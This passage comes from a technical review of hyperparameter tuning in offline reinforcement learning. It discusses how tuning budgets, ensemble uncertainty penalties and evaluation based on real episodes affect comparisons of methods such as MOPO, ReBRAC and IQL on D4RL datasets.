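The single setting used 20-step rollouts and penalised the ensemble standard deviation, which had tracked model error best in Lu and colleagues' tests. It beat MOPO by 43%, even though Yu and colleagues had tuned MOPO separately for each dataset. Better general choices therefore mattered more than tuning for each dataset over a poor range. Lu and colleagues had based those choices on simulator experiments with HalfCheetah and Hopper, so the setting was not entirely independent of the real environment, although Walker2d served as a fresh test.

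Tuning for each dataset added another 16 points, more than half of which came from taking the better of two settings. The researchers got the full gain with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. They tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of models, which took about 200 hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

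The best settings were often far from MOPO's original ones:

| Dataset | Rollout length, MOPO → tuned | Penalty weight, MOPO → tuned | Score, MOPO → tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| halfcheetah-medium | 1 → 6 | 1 → 5.9 | 46.5 → 45.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 5 → 5 | 1 → 4.6 | 67.6 → 104.2 |
| hopper-medium | 5 → 42 | 5 → 37.3 | 17.3 → 69.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 5 → 43 | 1 → 39.1 | 24.9 → 105.8 |
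| walker2d-random | 1 → 12 | 1 → 0.2 | 13.6 → 21.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 1 → 47 | 1 → 2.5 | 37.6 → 65.8 |

Across the 12 datasets, the tuned weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 and the rollout lengths from 5 to 47. The weights are not strictly comparable, because the search selected different types of penalty for different datasets. On hopper-medium-expert, however, the search kept MOPO's measure of uncertainty, and the score still rose from 24.9 to 105.8. A poor score for a penalised method may therefore reflect its settings more than its measure of uncertainty.

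Lu and colleagues conclude that longer rollouts with larger penalties typically work better. They argue this is because model errors come in short spikes, so a rollout can still be useful after a bad prediction if the penalty at that step is high enough. The result fits Sims and colleagues' account of why short rollouts fail.

Tuning did not solve every task. On pen-expert, the search raised MOPO's score from 15.1 to 50.6, while CQL scored 107.0.

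### Counting real episodes

If tuning is part of a method, a fair comparison has to count what it costs. Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same for every dataset. They then measure how good a policy the method delivers after a given number of real episodes:

1. Draw settings at random from the range and train 20 policies.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and store the returns.
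3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a developer who has to choose between them. Each trial reveals the return of one stored episode.
4. After each trial, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times and average the results.

The simulated developer follows a standard bandit rule, each time trying the policy whose average return so far, plus a bonus for having few trials, is highest. This produces a curve of true return against the number of episodes used. Papers have usually reported only the end of this curve, where tuning is unlimited.

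More trials do not always lead to a better choice. On hopper-medium, some policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum, and Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one policy always earns 95, while seven distractors earn 110 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 75. If a developer runs the steady policy and one distractor for one episode each, the distractor looks better half the time. If the developer runs all eight policies for one episode each, at least one distractor looks better than the steady policy 99% of the time. The choice improves only once the developer starts repeating trials.

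### Which methods did best

Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets: three from the simulated robots, three from the pen task, two from mazes and one from a simulated kitchen. No algorithm did well on every dataset, but ReBRAC and IQL stood out. ReBRAC, which trains two critics and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, came first on five datasets for at least one number of episodes, and IQL did so on four. Neither relies on a large ensemble, and both had better overall records than SAC-N and EDAC.

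The model-based methods did worse. MOPO, MOReL and COMBO (which combines MOPO with CQL's value penalty) never ranked above sixth on the six datasets outside the simulated robots, however many episodes the developer could use. They also failed to beat plain imitation on those datasets. Jackson and colleagues note that, within D4RL, the original papers tested these methods only on the simulated robots, so their settings may not suit many other tasks.

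Defenders of critic ensembles can object to the ranges. The range for SAC-N stopped at 200 critics, although An and colleagues had needed 500 on hopper-medium, one of the nine datasets. The range for EDAC's diversity weight ran from 0 to 1,000 to cover both the robots and the hand. If the draws are spread evenly over that range, more than 99% of them exceed 5, and a weight of 5 was already enough to ruin the score on hopper-medium-replay. A narrower range would probably have helped EDAC on the robots. But the test is designed to penalise a method that needs such different settings for different tasks, because a user with a new task would not know which part of the range to search.

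The results for MOReL need similar caution. Jackson and colleagues' version scored 27.0 on hopper-medium, while Kidambi and colleagues had reported 95.4. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that MOReL's published code calculated and tuned the threshold differently from the paper and had no HALT state. The new version also trained its policy with a different algorithm. The low score may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of stopping at unknown actions.

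### Two new algorithms from the same parts

Jackson and colleagues also built Unifloral, a single program whose settings include the components of many offline methods. They used it to create two algorithms without writing new code.

The first, TD3-AWR, combines the two leading methods by adding IQL's weighting to ReBRAC. ReBRAC imitates all recorded actions equally, whereas IQL gives more weight to those its critic rates as better than usual. Although TD3-AWR has more settings to tune, its curve was above ReBRAC's at every number of episodes on six of the nine datasets, and above IQL's on seven. It was below ReBRAC's throughout on one.

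The second, MoBRAC, trains ReBRAC on rollouts from MOPO's dynamics models. It outperformed the other model-based methods on six datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. The improvement came from training the policy differently, without a better measure of model uncertainty.

### Setting the penalty without real returns

The simplest alternative is to use one fixed setting for all tasks. Lu and colleagues' score of 49.0 is the best evidence that this can work for model-based methods, and EDAC's results with a weight of 1 support it on Hopper. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses one level of pessimism in all its test environments. It trains its critic using a second, more cautious policy and gradually reduces the allowed distance between the two policies to zero. A fixed setting can still depend on the true return if developers try several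 on the benchmark and publish the one that works best.

Another option is to choose the policy with the highest predicted return. This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, trained policies with many settings and ranked them by their critics' average value at the end of training. The rank correlation with performance was 0.67, which is useful but far from reliable, since it accounts for only about 45% of the variation in rank. The critics ranked the policies fairly well even though their estimates were too low.

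Predicted returns are much less suitable for choosing the penalty itself, because a weaker penalty usually raises the prediction whether or not the policy improves. Adding the predicted returns to Kidambi and colleagues' threshold experiment on Hopper shows the problem:

| Threshold | Predicted return | True return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 × largest disagreement | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.5 × | 3,075 | 3,360 |
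| 1.0 × | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 × | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The policy with no threshold has the highest prediction but is one of the worst. If the developer considers only policies trained with a threshold, the one with the highest prediction is the best.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tunes in two stages, neither of which uses the true return. Its method, TOReL, first sets the dynamics model and the uncertainty estimate by minimising a loss on the recorded data, then tunes the policy's training. It can tune MOPO and MOReL this way. For methods without a dynamics model, it trains one solely to choose their settings. However, a loss on recorded data cannot directly measure errors in places the data do not cover.

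Lu and colleagues' single setting uses an adaptive penalty. The developer fixes the penalty's average size, and the algorithm adjusts the weight λ during training to match. With a target of 1, an average uncertainty of 0.25 leads to a weight of 4, and an average of 2 leads to a weight of 0.5. The weight usually settled within 50 rounds of training. This removes arbitrary differences in scale between tasks, but it also removes some useful information, because if a better model halves the uncertainty everywhere, the weight doubles and the policy faces the same penalty as before. AEA and UNIQ also adjust pessimism without using real returns.

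No offline rule can determine the best degree of pessimism if the policy's future task is unknown, because the best degree can depend on that task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selected one optimistic and one pessimistic policy from a large offline pool before revealing the online task, then trained each for another 100,000 real steps. Pessimistic policies could do better when the task stayed close to the offline data, while optimistic ones could adapt better to a new task.

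### When a small tuning budget is realistic

Defenders of the published results can reply that many users are able to test a few policies. A company with a warehouse robot, for example, can run eight candidates under supervision and keep the best. Choosing one of eight also supplies at most three bits of information, which is far too little to specify a walking policy, so it can only select a good policy if training has already produced one. Plain SAC failed completely on hopper-medium, and choosing between equally bad policies would not have raised its score to EDAC's.

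This is a strong argument that penalties contribute to the reported gains, but a weaker one that disagreement shows how cautious to be, because the small amount of information taken from real returns often determines the level of caution.

The budget also has to be small in practice. Suppose two policies' average returns differ by 5 points, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 20. The developer needs about 128 episodes of each policy for the difference to be twice its standard error, or 1,024 episodes for eight policies. That may take minutes in a simulator, but it takes almost three years if each episode is a day of service on a bus route.

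Some policies are also too dangerous to try even once, such as a bad dosing rule for patients or a controller that could wreck the only available robot. *From Observation to Intervention* calls for choosing settings from historical data alone because testing unproven policies on a real bus line is riskier. Users who cannot test policies cannot expect the scores that developers reached by testing every setting, so results from a single setting fixed in advance are a better guide for them.
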